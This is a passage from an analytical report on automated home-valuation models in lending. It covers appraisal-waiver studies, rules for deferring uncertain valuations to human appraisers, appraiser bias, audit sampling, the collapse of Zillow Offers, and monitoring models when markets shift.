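The second row adjusts for credit score, debts, loan size, the loan as a share of the home's value, the state and the date, among other things. The adjustment removes 0.22 percentage points of the raw 0.31-point gap, so about 70% of the apparent benefit of a waiver comes from safer borrowers and loans. This fits Bosshardt, Doerner and Xu's finding that even among eligible loans, waivers are more common for less risky borrowers and for refinancings. In Karamon and McManus's sample, refinancings made up 87% of the waiver loans and 55% of the appraised ones.

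The third row deals with differences the data don't record. ACE selects loans using unpublished criteria, so Karamon and McManus looked for something that affected a loan's chance of a waiver without otherwise affecting default. They used whether Freddie Mac already had a value forecast for the property. This reduced the estimated benefit by 57%, and the result was too imprecise to rule out no benefit, as they acknowledge in a footnote. A weakness of the method is that homes without a forecast may be unusual or rarely sold, which could make it harder for a borrower in trouble to sell and avoid default.

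None of the three rows measures the effect of the eligibility rule. Both groups of loans satisfied it, and the study leaves out manufactured homes, investment properties and buildings with two to four units because they never qualified, so it can't show whether Freddie Mac was right to exclude them. The study compares ACE's decisions on eligible loans, but its appraised group combines loans for which ACE refused a waiver with loans whose lenders were offered one but got an appraisal anyway. Suppose 16% of the appraised loans were refusals that defaulted twice as often as all other loans. Those refusals alone would make the default rate of waiver loans 14% lower than that of appraised loans, even if an appraisal made no difference to any loan.

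On that reading, the result mildly favors declining, because it means that ACE sends riskier loans to appraisers. It doesn't show that the appraisers made those loans safer, or that models value homes better than appraisers. Still, it is reassuring that the waiver loans didn't do worse, because lenders can choose whether to use a waiver, and one might expect them to use it most eagerly for homes that an appraiser would mark down.

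Default is also a poor measure of valuation error. Most people who fall behind have lost income, and because house prices rose strongly during much of the period, owners who couldn't pay could often sell for more than they owed. Waiver borrowers were also more likely to pay off their loans early (about twice as likely for loans made before mid-2020), and a loan that has been paid off can't default. Karamon and McManus acknowledge that this gives waiver loans an advantage.

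The Appraisal Institute (2025), which represents appraisers and has little reason to praise waivers, reports similar findings from the AEI Housing Center. Among loans of a similar size relative to the home's value, those with waivers had lower average default rates, which it attributes to tight credit rules and careful management of the models. Waivers covered 28% of the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought in March 2026, according to the Appraisal Institute (2026), and they are still concentrated in refinancings. Many of those homes are already in the two companies' databases, so the results may not apply to purchases of homes that are not.

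### What better evidence would need

The mortgage study, the iBuyer records and the Oslo simulations all lack random assignment. A trial on default rates would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between rates of 0.64% and 0.55% would take about 115,000 loans per group. Freddie Mac has enough loans, but it would have to waive appraisals on many that its own rule had excluded from waivers.

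Researchers could instead study changes to the eligibility rule, which would be cheaper. In early 2025 Fannie Mae began allowing waivers on more loans worth 80% to 90% of the home's value, and according to the Appraisal Institute, their use in that band rose from about 2% in February to about 17% in September. Researchers could compare loans in the band before and after the change, using loans in neighbouring bands to allow for shifts in the market. The borrowers didn't cause the change, so this would come closer to isolating the effect of the rule. The comparison will take time, though, because in Karamon and McManus's data the gap between waiver and appraised loans was negligible at first and took about 50 months to reach 0.12 percentage points.

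A lender can measure valuation error without waiting for anyone to default. It can store the model's estimate for every home it declines, order appraisals on a random sample of the homes it accepts, and, when a home later sells, compare both values with the sale price after adjusting for market changes. If one home in ten sells within two years, 5,000 extra appraisals would yield about 500 sales. The appraisals would cost $2.5 million at $500 each, the fee Karamon and McManus assume. They estimate that ACE had saved borrowers about $1.63 billion in appraisal fees by mid-2023.

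## How declined assets should reach people, and whether people value them better

A lender that orders a full appraisal for every home its model declines often wastes money. It needs to know why the model declined and how well a person is likely to do in its place. If the model declined because the land area was missing, someone with access to the land register can find it in five minutes. If it declined because nothing similar has sold for ten years, an appraiser may spend a day on the home and still be far from the eventual price.

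### From a second model to a full inspection

The cheapest step is to try a second AVM, which may have fuller records or more sales. The next options combine an AVM with human work, and the European AVM Alliance has named several of them. In an analyst-assisted AVM, a professional who need not be a qualified surveyor checks and supplements the estimate. In an AVM-assisted appraisal, often called a desktop appraisal, a surveyor turns the estimate into a valuation that meets the legal requirements, without visiting the home. A drive-by adds a view of the home from the street, which is enough to confirm that it exists and that the outside seems sound.

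A lender can also pay someone who isn't an appraiser to measure and photograph the interior, then have an appraiser value the home from a desk. In a full inspection, the appraiser goes inside. Roughly, the main steps help as follows:

| Step | Missing data | Few sales | Rare kind of asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | If its records are fuller | If it has other sales | Seldom |
| Analyst-assisted estimate | Facts in documents or from a phone call | A little | No |
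| Desktop appraisal | Facts on paper | Partly, by adjusting older or more distant sales | Partly |
| Data collection, then valuation | Yes, including condition | As for a desktop appraisal | Partly |
| Full inspection | Yes | No more than a desktop appraisal | Best chance, but still uncertain |

*Appraisal Accuracy and Automated Valuation Models in Rural Areas* (Bogin and Shui, 2019) gives some idea of how much an AVM can improve with better data. Bogin and Shui trained several models on American rural homes, using details that appraisers had recorded. Their best model, a random forest, had a typical error of 0.30 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 30%. When they gave it only a few basic characteristics, such as bedrooms, age and state, the error rose to 0.40. That gap overstates what a visit would add, because the fuller records also included floor area, which many AVMs already have.

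They also tried to make up for scarce rural sales by adding urban ones. With one urban home for every two rural homes, the random forest's error on rural homes fell to 0.18. The gain is surprisingly large for sales from a different kind of market, and their other methods got slightly worse, so a lender should reproduce the result before relying on it.

The European AVM Alliance warns that an analyst or surveyor who changes an AVM's output removes its objectivity and may introduce bias. The Alliance promotes AVMs, but its concern is valid. Lenders can reduce this risk by letting analysts correct facts about a property but not its estimated value. If an analyst corrects the farmhouse's land area to twelve acres, the lender can run the model again, and the home will go to a valuer because it exceeds the limit on land area. Analysts also shouldn't choose which estimates to check, because people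 in Pollestad and Oust's Oslo simulation were worse at identifying uncertain estimates than the model's own measure of uncertainty.

### When a person is worth asking

Computer scientists call the general problem "learning to defer." *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave an early formal treatment of it for programs that sort cases into classes. Their program learns from examples of an expert's decisions, so it can adapt to that expert's strengths.

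Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, extended the idea to numbers such as prices. In their framework, relying on the model costs its error, and asking an expert costs the expert's error plus a base cost. A lender should therefore route a home when

E[ loss from the model ] > E[ loss from the person ] + cost of asking

If several experts are available, the lender picks the one with the lowest total, provided that total is below the model's expected loss. An expert can be another model, so the rule covers a second AVM, a desktop appraisal and a full inspection. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) uses the same costs.

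The cost-based rule from Cheng and colleagues is a special case. If its cost includes only the appraiser's fee, the rule leaves out the appraiser's own error.

An invented example shows what that omission can cost. Suppose again that each dollar of error costs the lender 2 cents, so on a $400,000 home each percentage point of error costs $80. Each cell gives the average error and the total cost, including any fee:

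| Home | Model alone | Desktop ($150) | Photographs and desktop ($250) | Full inspection ($600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat with few bidders | 8%, $640 | 8%, $790 | 8%, $890 | 8%, $1,240 |
| House in unknown condition | 12%, $960 | 12%, $1,110 | 6%, $730 | 5%, $1,000 |
| Farmhouse with few sales nearby | 15%, $1,200 | 14%, $1,270 | 14%, $1,370 | 13%, $1,640 |
| Converted chapel | 30%, $2,400 | 18%, $1,590 | 15%, $1,450 | 10%, $1,400 |

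A fixed cut-off of 7.5%, based only on the $600 fee, would send all four homes to a full inspection, at a total cost of $5,280. That is $80 more than never declining, which would cost $5,200. Choosing the cheapest option for each home would cost $3,970. That means using the model for the flat and the farmhouse, photographs for the house, and a full inspection for the chapel.

A person would value the farmhouse nearly as badly as the model does, so paying for an appraisal would barely improve the estimate. The lender may still want to lend less against the farmhouse or refuse the loan. If the lender needs a value that meets professional standards, it has to pay a valuer anyway.

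Experiments on other tasks suggest that such cases are common. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether an animal was present in photographs from wildlife cameras. A program had already deferred on every photograph because it was uncertain. Without seeing the program's answer, people were right 66.3% of the time when that answer was correct, but only 50.5% of the time, about chance, when it was wrong. A house with no comparable sales may be hard for both people and programs to value, just as a distant animal in long grass is hard for either to see.

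A lender that buys its AVM usually can't retrain it. Mao and colleagues' version for this situation leaves the model unchanged and learns only when to defer and to which expert. Minimising the deferral cost directly is computationally hard because the cost jumps whenever a case switches from the model to an expert. They therefore minimise an easier substitute, and prove that a rule close to the best on the substitute is also close to the best on the real cost.

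The practical obstacle to learning when to defer is data. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the method needs the true outcome to judge the human decision-makers. A lender therefore needs properties with a model estimate, an appraisal and a later sale. It may have hundreds of these for suburban houses but none for chapels. The chapel's errors in the table are guesses, so a written exclusion is a better reason to send it to a person than a learned rule.

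### How accurate appraisers are

Appraisers usually know the price a buyer has agreed to pay, which makes it hard to tell how accurate they would be without it. *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) compares two appraisals of each of 8,533 foreclosed homes that Fannie Mae sold between 2012 and 2015. Fannie Mae had each home appraised before listing it, and a second appraiser valued it for the buyer's lender within six months. Nobody altered the homes in between, but only the second appraiser knew the contract price.

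| Compared with the contract price | Appraiser didn't know it | Appraiser knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10% | 60.6% | 84.3% |
| Exactly equal | 3.0% | 19.2% |
| Average difference | 1.0% below | 4.0% above |

Of the appraisers who knew the contract price, 92.7% valued the property at or above it. They chose comparable sales with prices above it, and adjusted those prices upwards more than the other appraisers did. They nearly always gave more weight to the higher adjusted prices when a plain average would have fallen short of the contract price, but rarely did so when the average was already high enough. After allowing for market changes, their values were on average 4.2% higher than the other appraisers' values. In the published version, Eriksen and colleagues report a gap of between 4.2% and 8.3%.

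So the 84.3% is a poor measure of skill, because these appraisers had seen the contract price. The 60.6% is more relevant to home-equity loans and refinancing, which have no contract price. It is close to the 62.7% that Zillow reports for unlisted homes, but the two figures are hardly comparable. Foreclosed homes are probably harder to value than most, and the first appraisal came an average of 82 days before the second, while local prices rose by 1.6%.

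The two appraisers often disagreed about the home itself. They gave it the same condition rating only 55.9% of the time and the same construction quality rating 60.1% of the time. Their figures for living area differed by more than 1% in 59.4% of cases, and they counted different numbers of bedrooms in 8.7%. An inspection would probably reveal the rotten roof, but the data it produces are less reliable than they look on the form.

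These results give a rough estimate of the cost of asking an appraiser. If appraisers' errors are normally distributed around zero, getting 60.6% of values within 10% implies a standard deviation of about 11.7% and an average absolute error of about 9.4%. On a $400,000 home, that error costs the lender $752. Adding a $600 fee brings the total to $1,352, more than half of which comes from the appraiser's error. Sending the home to an appraiser therefore saves money only if the model's average absolute error exceeds 16.9%. If appraisers were never wrong, the threshold would be 7.5%.

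In the South Carolina test, estimates with an FSD above the cut-off of 12 had an average error of 16.1%, so a lender that sent all those homes to appraisers would roughly break even or lose slightly. It would gain on the homes with an FSD of 20, where the average error was 19.3%. For a $1.2 million home, the fee is smaller relative to the value, so the threshold falls to about 11.9%. These figures are only a guide because they combine different homes and years, and because appraisers may do worse on homes that are hard for a model to value.

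Appraisers seem to do worse on rural homes. Using loan applications from 2012 to 2016, Bogin and Shui found that about 25% of rural appraisals were more than 5% above the contract price, compared with 12.7% of urban ones. Their random forest also had a larger error on rural homes (0.30) than on urban ones (0.19). But their ordinary regression did slightly better on rural homes, so it isn't clear that rural homes are harder for every model.

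Some appraisers may also distort the facts. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* examines cases in which one appraiser described the same home more than once. When the contract price was above an AVM's estimate, some appraisers appeared to understate the features of a comparable home, which makes the home they are valuing look better. Among highly leveraged borrowers, those whose appraisals contained such inconsistencies were 9.8% more likely to fall seriously behind on their payments. A large gap between the contract price and the AVM's estimate is a good reason to check the appraiser's descriptions against earlier reports.

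Few studies directly compare appraisers with AVMs. A fair comparison would check appraisals by people who didn't know the price, and AVM estimates for the same homes, against later sales. Eriksen and colleagues had such appraisals but used them to study bias. Bogin and Shui tested models, but their appraisals came only from people who knew the price.

### What the valuer should see

A valuer who sees the model's estimate may drift towards it, as appraisers do with a contract price. On a declined home this can do a lot of harm. Suppose the appraiser's errors have a standard deviation of 12% and the model's 30%, and the two are independent. An appraiser who moves halfway towards the model's figure ends up with

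½ × √(12² + 30²) = 16.2%

which is worse than ignoring the model. The best weight for the model is only about 14%, which gives 11.1%. The lender can apply that weight itself after the appraiser has finished, but only if the appraiser formed an independent opinion.

Bondi and colleagues compared different messages shown with the wildlife photographs. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the program had deferred, perhaps because the message made them look harder. Showing the program's answer lowered accuracy. When people saw a wrong answer and weren't told that the program had deferred, they were right only 41.9% of the time.

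Telling people about a refusal can also do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in written cases. Clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 50% when they saw wrong predictions from an AI system. When the system withheld those predictions and showed that it was deferring, accuracy was 55%, not significantly different from 62%. But the clinicians then missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% when they worked alone. They may have taken a withheld prediction about a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this.

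The results may differ because the system in that study still showed its predictions for other diseases, while the wildlife program either showed its answer or didn't. An appraiser might likewise read a refusal as a warning and value the home lower. A lender can test this by mentioning the refusal in a random half of its files and comparing the appraisals in both halves with later sale prices.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) builds this problem into the routing rule. The lender would decide jointly whether to ask a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the model's. The expected loss from asking a person then depends on what they are shown. The method learns from past cases how people respond to each display, and can adjust to a new fee without retraining. In tests on house prices and two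 other tasks, it did as well as the alternatives or better. But it needs examples of each display, and a lender that has always shown appraisers the model's figure has no record of how they value assets without it.

Until a lender has such records, the safest procedure is to give the valuer the property's facts and the reason the model declined, but not the model's estimate. The valuer submits a value, then sees the estimate and may revise the value with a written explanation. The lender keeps both versions.

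The reason should be specific enough to act on. A valuer can start from "land area missing" or "no sale of this type within ten miles", but gets little from "low confidence". It also helps to list relevant information the model lacked. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), researchers hid three of eight features, including the quality of materials, from a model that predicted house prices, while people could see all eight. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes an experiment in which the model instead had information about houses that people lacked, and some of its explanations highlighted where that information came from. A lender could use similar designs to test its own forms.

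### Queues and deadlines

Every home that joins the valuers' queue delays the homes behind it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add this delay to the cost of asking. Their setting is a language model that passes questions to experts, but the arithmetic carries over. If each waiting case costs c a day, and the experts finish one case on any given day with probability μ, the expected cost of clearing a queue of b cases is

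c × b(b + 1) / (2μ)

If a valuer finishes one home a day and each day of delay costs the lender $20 per home, adding a home to a queue of two costs $60 in delay. Adding one to a queue of 29 costs $600, as much as the appraisal itself, and more if other homes keep arriving. On a $400,000 home, the model's average error would then have to exceed about 24% before sending the home to the valuer was worth the cost.

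This makes sense for ordinary houses, but a lender shouldn't apply it to everything. In Saketos and colleagues' model, a full queue forces the system to accept the program's answer. If a lender did the same, its AVM would value even excluded assets, such as chapels, whenever the appraisers' queue was full. Written exclusions should apply however long the queue is, even if the borrower has to wait or the lender has to hire another firm.

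If a valuer hasn't finished within a set time, say ten working days, the file should go to another valuer. The lender should never fall back on the model's figure, because a loan officer who preferred that figure could then get it by letting the deadline pass.

### Checking homes that the model accepted

If appraisers value only the declined homes, the lender learns little about the model's errors on the homes it accepts. Sale prices will eventually reveal some of those errors, but a home-equity borrower may stay for decades. Saketos and colleagues describe how a system can go wrong as a result. Suppose the first ten homes with a certain confidence score go to appraisers, and by luck the model has valued all ten well. The system then starts accepting every home with that score, so it gets no more appraisals that could correct the mistake.

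Their remedy is to assume the highest error rate that the evidence reasonably allows. After ten estimates without a large error, the 95% upper bound on the rate of large errors is still 26%, so a cautious system keeps sending similar homes to people. Once it has enough evidence it stops, and it may then miss a small group of bad estimates among many good ones. A lender should therefore also send a random sample of accepted homes to valuers indefinitely.

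The sample need not be uniform. Suppose the model accepts 10,000 homes a year, 1,000 of them close to the cut-off. The lender audits 10% of those and 1% of the other 9,000, and finds 15 large errors in the first 100 audits and four in the other 90. The raw rate is 19 in 190, or 10%. But each audit near the cut-off represents ten homes and each of the others represents 100, so the estimated rate for all accepted homes is

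(15 × 10 + 4 × 100) / 10,000 = 5.5%

At $600 each, the 190 appraisals cost $114,000, or about $11 for every home the model accepts.

A disagreement between the valuer and the model doesn't show which is wrong. Suppose the model's errors on accepted homes have a standard deviation of 7%, and the valuers' errors have one of 12%. If the errors are normal and independent, the two values will differ by more than 20% for about 15% of homes, although the model's own error will exceed 20% for only 0.4%. A lender that counted every such disagreement as a model error would shut down a good model. Lenders should instead order a second independent appraisal when the gap is large, and check both values against the sale price if the home later sells.

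Valuers shouldn't know which files are audits, since they might take less care over a home that the model has already accepted. If only declined homes come with a reason for refusal, valuers could identify the audits by its absence. The lender can instead give every file the same checklist and mark a few items for special attention on both declined and audited homes.

Audits also take valuers' time away from declined homes. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), a paper on moderating online posts, warns that reserving some reviewers to label cases can waste capacity when the number of incoming cases fluctuates. But audits can be done later, so a lender can select homes for audit at random each day and have valuers complete the audits when the queue is short, as long as they value each home as of the original date.

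Valuers' figures can later help the lender decide whether to extend the model's approval. The lender should store the facts, the valuer's independent value and any later sale price separately. The facts can go into the AVM's records straight away. The valuer's figure shouldn't be used in place of a sale price, because a model trained on appraisals by people who knew the contract price would learn to overvalue homes by a few percent. For lakeside cottages, the appraisals can give an early indication while the lender waits for enough sales. Those sales will also show how accurate each valuer was before seeing the model's figure, so the lender can replace the assumed 9.4% in its routing rule with its own valuers' record.

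## Do the limits hold when the market changes?

A back-test measures a model's accuracy in the market where the test homes sold. Suppose a lender approves its AVM for suburban houses in March, and by November mortgage rates have risen and prices are 6% lower. A house that qualified in March still meets the written limits because its type, floor area and plot haven't changed, but the tested error rate no longer applies to it. The error rate can also stop applying to some houses when buyers no longer want long commutes, a river floods a street for the first time, or a new law bans holiday lets where investors had been buying.

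Statisticians separate two kinds of change. If x is a home's recorded characteristics and y is its price, then

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Here p(x) is the mix of homes submitted for valuation, and p(y | x) is what homes with given characteristics sell for. Suppose a model errs by 15% on farmhouses and 5% on other houses. If farmhouses grow from 5% to 20% of requests, the average error rises from 5.5% to 7%, although the model is as accurate as before on each type. A distance test detects this change before any of these homes sells, because it flags more of the requests.

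When prices fall, p(y | x) changes but the characteristics don't, so each house gets the same dissimilarity index in November as in March, and no test based on characteristics can detect the fall. Adding the date as a characteristic doesn't help, because every new request is later than every past sale, and the test would flag either all new requests or none.

Statistical methods can detect the second kind of change only from prices, but people often hear about its cause sooner. A lender can suspend its model for a flooded street the same day. A written rule requiring a minimum number of recent sales also responds to the market automatically. If the minimum is 15, a house that had 24 similar sales nearby in a busy year falls outside the perimeter when sales halve to 12.

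### Zillow Offers

Zillow's home-buying business, Zillow Offers, is the best-known case of a valuation business failing in a changing market. It began in 2018 as an iBuyer that repaired homes before reselling them. Pricing homes for resale is harder than valuing them for a loan, because Zillow also had to predict prices three to six months ahead, according to a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire. Zillow's staff adjusted the website's estimate, and other models then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how much its value would change in the meantime.

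DelPrete (2023), in *Emerging Models in Residential Real Estate*, reports that iBuyers held homes for around 90 days and typically gained 3% to 5% from rising prices, but gained 10% in the summer of 2021. Suppose a firm values a home at $400,000 and plans to resell it for $440,000 because it expects another 10% rise. If prices rise by only 3%, the firm gets $412,000, which is $28,000 less than it planned, even though its valuation was correct on the day it bought the home.

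Zillow aimed to keep its average result per home between a 2% loss and a 2% profit. In the second quarter of 2021 it made 5.76%, largely because prices had risen so fast. On 18 October it stopped signing purchase contracts, citing a shortage of renovation capacity. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports from the same letter that by November Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% per home in the fourth quarter. On 2 November it decided to close the business, and Zillow (2021) announced a write-down of about $304 million on homes it had bought for more than it expected to sell them for.

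The write-downs for the whole year came to $407.9 million, according to Zillow's *Form 10-K*, and the division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax. Overpaying therefore explains a little under half of the loss. The division had already lost $320 million in 2020. Zillow's forecasts were also too pessimistic at the end. It sold the remaining homes faster and at much smaller losses than it had expected, losing about $25,000 on each before interest (The Real Deal, 2022).

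People disagree about the cause. Rich Barton, then Zillow's chief executive, blamed the unpredictability of house prices, while shareholders who sued the company blamed its managers. The shareholders alleged that Zillow's models had been underestimating how fast prices were rising, so the company was losing homes to other buyers and missing its purchase targets. They alleged that staff then raised offers, in a program called Project Ketchup, by an average of 4% to 8% above the price set by the algorithm and the company's own analysts (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2022), in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc*). Zillow's lawyers denied fraud. In October 2026 the company agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge still has to approve the deal (Stempel (2026), in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*).

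Amit Seru, who co-wrote the iBuyer study with Buchak and colleagues, gives a third explanation in Kiger's *Flip Flop* (2021). He says Zillow entered the market late and tried to catch up by buying less standard homes, which are harder to value and more likely to have hidden faults. He also says it bid more for ordinary homes than its own model estimated they were worth.

At the end of 2021, Opendoor was listing homes for more than it had paid, while Zillow was listing them for less, according to *Opendoor vs. Zillow* (2021), an article on DelPrete's website. Both firms faced a cooling market, so the market can't fully explain Zillow's trouble. But Opendoor also struggled when the market became volatile in 2022, and it responded by buying far fewer homes and making lower offers (*One Year Later* (2022)). Zillow's decisions probably made a problem both firms shared much worse, though nobody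 outside the company can say how much each cause contributed.

### Whether declining would have saved Zillow

Limits on unusual homes would have excluded the less standard ones that Seru describes, but not ordinary homes bought at the wrong point in the market. A confidence score for current value could even have encouraged more buying, because Zillow's estimates of current value were improving while the company overpaid. Zillow updated its website's estimates in June 2021 to follow market trends more closely, and *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* found that their average error fell from 4.36% in the three months before the update to 3.41% in the three months after.

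A rule based on Zillow's own 2% band looks more promising. The second-quarter profit was nearly three times the upper limit, and Zillow reported it on 5 August, with more than half of the third quarter left. If Zillow had suspended buying whenever profit went above or below the band, it would probably have avoided many of its worst purchases. But managers would have had to treat an unexpected profit as a warning that their forecasts were unreliable. The obvious response was to forecast faster growth and bid more, which would have made things worse once prices cooled. A suspension therefore needs to last until the firm has both corrected its forecast and widened its margin for forecasting errors.

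Staff would also have had to follow the rule. If the allegations are true, people overrode the model, and they could have overridden a refusal to bid too. A suspension also doesn't cancel existing contracts. Two weeks after Zillow stopped signing new contracts, it still expected to lose $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own.

Zillow had suspended buying once before, in every market early in the pandemic, and had resumed everywhere by August 2020. The pause added $5.5 million to that year's expenses, Zillow reported, and left it with fewer homes to sell while prices were rising. The lost sales may have cost Zillow more than the added expenses, so a firm that suspends buying at every sign of trouble will lose money on some false alarms.

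### Why past errors stop being a guide

After a fall in prices, new errors crowd towards the high end of the ranking of past errors, so the conformal guarantee no longer holds. An FSD estimated before the fall has the same problem. Suppose errors are normal and the market changes so that a model values every home 6% too high. The share of prices inside its 90% ranges becomes:

| FSD before the change | Width of the 90% range | Prices inside it after the change |
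|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±8.2% | 67% |
| 10% | ±16.4% | 84% |
| 20% | ±32.9% | 88% |

The ranges fail most often for the homes that the model was best at valuing, because those homes had the narrowest ranges and so the least room for extra error. A confidence cut-off accepts these same homes.

One remedy is to recalculate the ranges and FSDs with more weight on recent sales. Hjort and colleagues mention weighting by time as an alternative to weighting by distance. A lender might halve a sale's weight for every three months of age. In a segment with 100 sales a month, this leaves the equivalent of about 870 equally weighted sales, which is plenty. In a segment with five sales a month, it leaves about 43. Halving the weight every month would follow the market more closely, but would leave the smaller segment with only 15.

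Bellotti's 2017 study applied conformal prediction to London house sales from 2009 to 2014 and focused on adjusting for price changes over time. *Aggregating Algorithm for Prediction of Packs* (2017) used the same sales to test a different approach, training a separate model on each month of the first year and combining the models' predictions for later sales. Algorithms of this kind shift weight towards the models that have predicted best so far. That helps if the market comes to resemble one of the earlier months, but not if prices rise above every model's prediction, because a weighted average is never higher than the highest prediction.

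A lender can also adjust the width of its ranges after each sale. If the price falls outside a 90% range, the lender widens later ranges by 0.9 percentage points on each side, and if the price falls inside, it narrows them by 0.1. When one price in ten falls outside, the changes cancel out. When 16 in 100 do, the ranges widen by 6 points on each side over those 100 sales. This eventually restores the stated coverage, but it leaves every estimate 6% too high. Lowering the estimates is better if the lender can be sure of the 6%.

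Valuations based on recent prices can also be wrong. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied Cook County's introduction of boosted trees in three areas in successive years. In the southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods had nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while those in the most expensive fifth had risen by about a quarter. The boosted trees valued each neighbourhood at roughly the level its prices had reached. In 2023 prices stopped rising in the neighbourhoods where they had risen most, so the new values there were too high. In Chicago, prices kept rising in the neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest, and the same method valued those neighbourhoods too low. Giving recent sales more weight helps a model adjust sooner after a turning point, but no weighting of past sales can predict when one will come.

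### When to suspend a model's approval

Appendix B leaves lenders to set their own testing frequency, and Liu points out that laws on auditing algorithms usually follow the calendar or changes to the software. Liu recommends that fairness audits follow the market instead, so that they take place once cheap and expensive homes start to rise at different rates. The same reasoning applies to accuracy. A hypothetical lender could check each segment every month and suspend approval if any of these limits fails:

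| Measure | Suspend if | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed error, latest 100 sales | More than 3% from zero | Prices have moved |
| Large-error rate | Upper bound is above 12% | Prices have become more scattered |
| Range coverage, latest 100 sales | Below 80% for 90% ranges | Ranges are too narrow or off-centre |
| Hit rate | Down by a fifth in three months | Sales are drying up, or a data feed has failed |
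| Age of comparable sales | Median above nine months | Values reflect an old market |

The signed error counts overvaluations as positive and undervaluations as negative, so its average measures bias. A lender that monitors only the size of errors could miss a general fall in prices, because that measure responds weakly to it. If a model with an FSD of 10% starts valuing homes 6% too high on average, its average absolute error rises only from 8.0% to 9.4%. Its large-error rate rises from 4.6% to 8.5%, which could still pass the 12% limit with 400 sales. The average signed error moves from zero to 6%. In a sample of 100 sales, that change is six times its standard error, while the rise in the average absolute error is only about 2.3 times its standard error.

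Random variation will cause some false alarms. With 40 segments, a limit of three standard errors on the signed error should cause about one false suspension a year if each month's sample is new. A limit of two standard errors would cause nearly two a month, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

While a segment is suspended, human appraisers should value its homes. A second AVM is a poor substitute because it was probably trained on the same sales and is out of date in the same way. The lender can test the model on the segment in the background, as with the lakeside cottages, before approving it there again.

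### How late the alarm comes

A sale price can reach the lender months after the buyer and seller agreed on it, because the sale must first close and be recorded. Suppose prices start to fall in January, and the estimates from a model that nobody updates become too high by another 1% each month. Recorded prices reach the lender three months after the agreement. The lender averages the signed error over three months of sales and suspends the model when the average reaches 3%.

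The model's errors on sales agreed in February, March and April are 2%, 3% and 4%, an average of 3%. The lender does not see the April prices until the end of July. By then the model's estimates are 7% too high, and a lender making 200 loans a month has made 1,400 since prices began to fall. For a new loan at 80% of the estimate, with a forecast standard deviation (FSD) of 10%, the chance that the loan exceeds the home's value has risen from 0.6% to 3.6%.

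In general, the overvaluation when the alarm sounds is roughly

b + g × (d + (w − 1)/2)

where b is the limit, g is the monthly fall, d is the delay in months and w is the number of months in the average. Lowering the limit reduces only the first term. Better data on prices reduces the delay:

| Prices that the lender monitors | Alarm at the end of | Overvaluation by then | Loans made |
|---|---|---|---|
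| Recorded sales, three-month average | July | 7% | 1,400 |
| Recorded sales, one-month average | June | 6% | 1,200 |
| Agreed prices one month old, three-month average | May | 5% | 1,000 |

The one-month average uses fewer sales, so it causes more false alarms. If prices fall by 2% a month instead, the lender using recorded sales gets its alarm in June, a month sooner, but by then the model's valuations are already 12% too high.

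Asking prices are available even earlier. *Opendoor vs. Zillow* recommends comparing what an iBuyer paid for each home with its current listing price, because homes usually sell for a few percent less than their listing price. A lender has no resales to track, but it could compare asking prices for newly listed homes with estimates from a version of the model that had no access to those listings. Sellers may be slow to accept that prices have fallen, so asking prices are better for prompting an early check than for deciding how far to lower the estimates.

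### Markets with few sales

American home sales fell sharply after mortgage rates rose in 2022, and they were still low in 2026. Fewer sales weaken the estimates and also delay the alarm. Suppose the three-month average in the example contained about 100 sales. If sales drop to a third of that level, the lender needs nine months to collect as many, and the alarm comes at the end of October, when the model's valuations are 10% too high. The lender could keep the three-month average, but with a third of the sales it would have to accept more false alarms or raise the limit to about 5%.

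There is little independent evidence of how accurate AVMs have been when markets change. ATTOM (2026), a data vendor, argues that a shortage of recent sales limits models that depend on them. It sells a model trained on 30 years of sales, adjusted for price changes, and reports a median error of 2.9%, with more than 80% of values within 10% of the sale price. If errors were normally distributed, a median that low would put about 98% of values within 10%, so unless the true share is far above 80%, the model makes many more large errors than the median suggests. ATTOM tested the model across a decade of sales but gives no separate figure for the years with few sales.

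Zillow's published median error for homes not on the market was 7.26% in its report for 2021, when sales were brisk, 7.01% in July 2025 and 7.20% in August 2026. This rough comparison suggests that national accuracy held steady, although improvements to Zillow's model may have masked some decline. The national median is also a poor guide to districts where sales almost stopped, since few homes there sell and enter the test. A lender could learn more by taking the segments where sales fell most and comparing the model's errors before and after the fall, with other segments as a control.

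## Whose property is declined, and who pays for it?

When sales fall, some owners lose access to automated valuations long before others. Suppose an AVM may value only homes with at least 15 similar sales nearby in the past year. Homes in a suburb with 60 such sales would still qualify if half of those sales disappeared, but homes in a village with 16 would stop qualifying after a loss of two.

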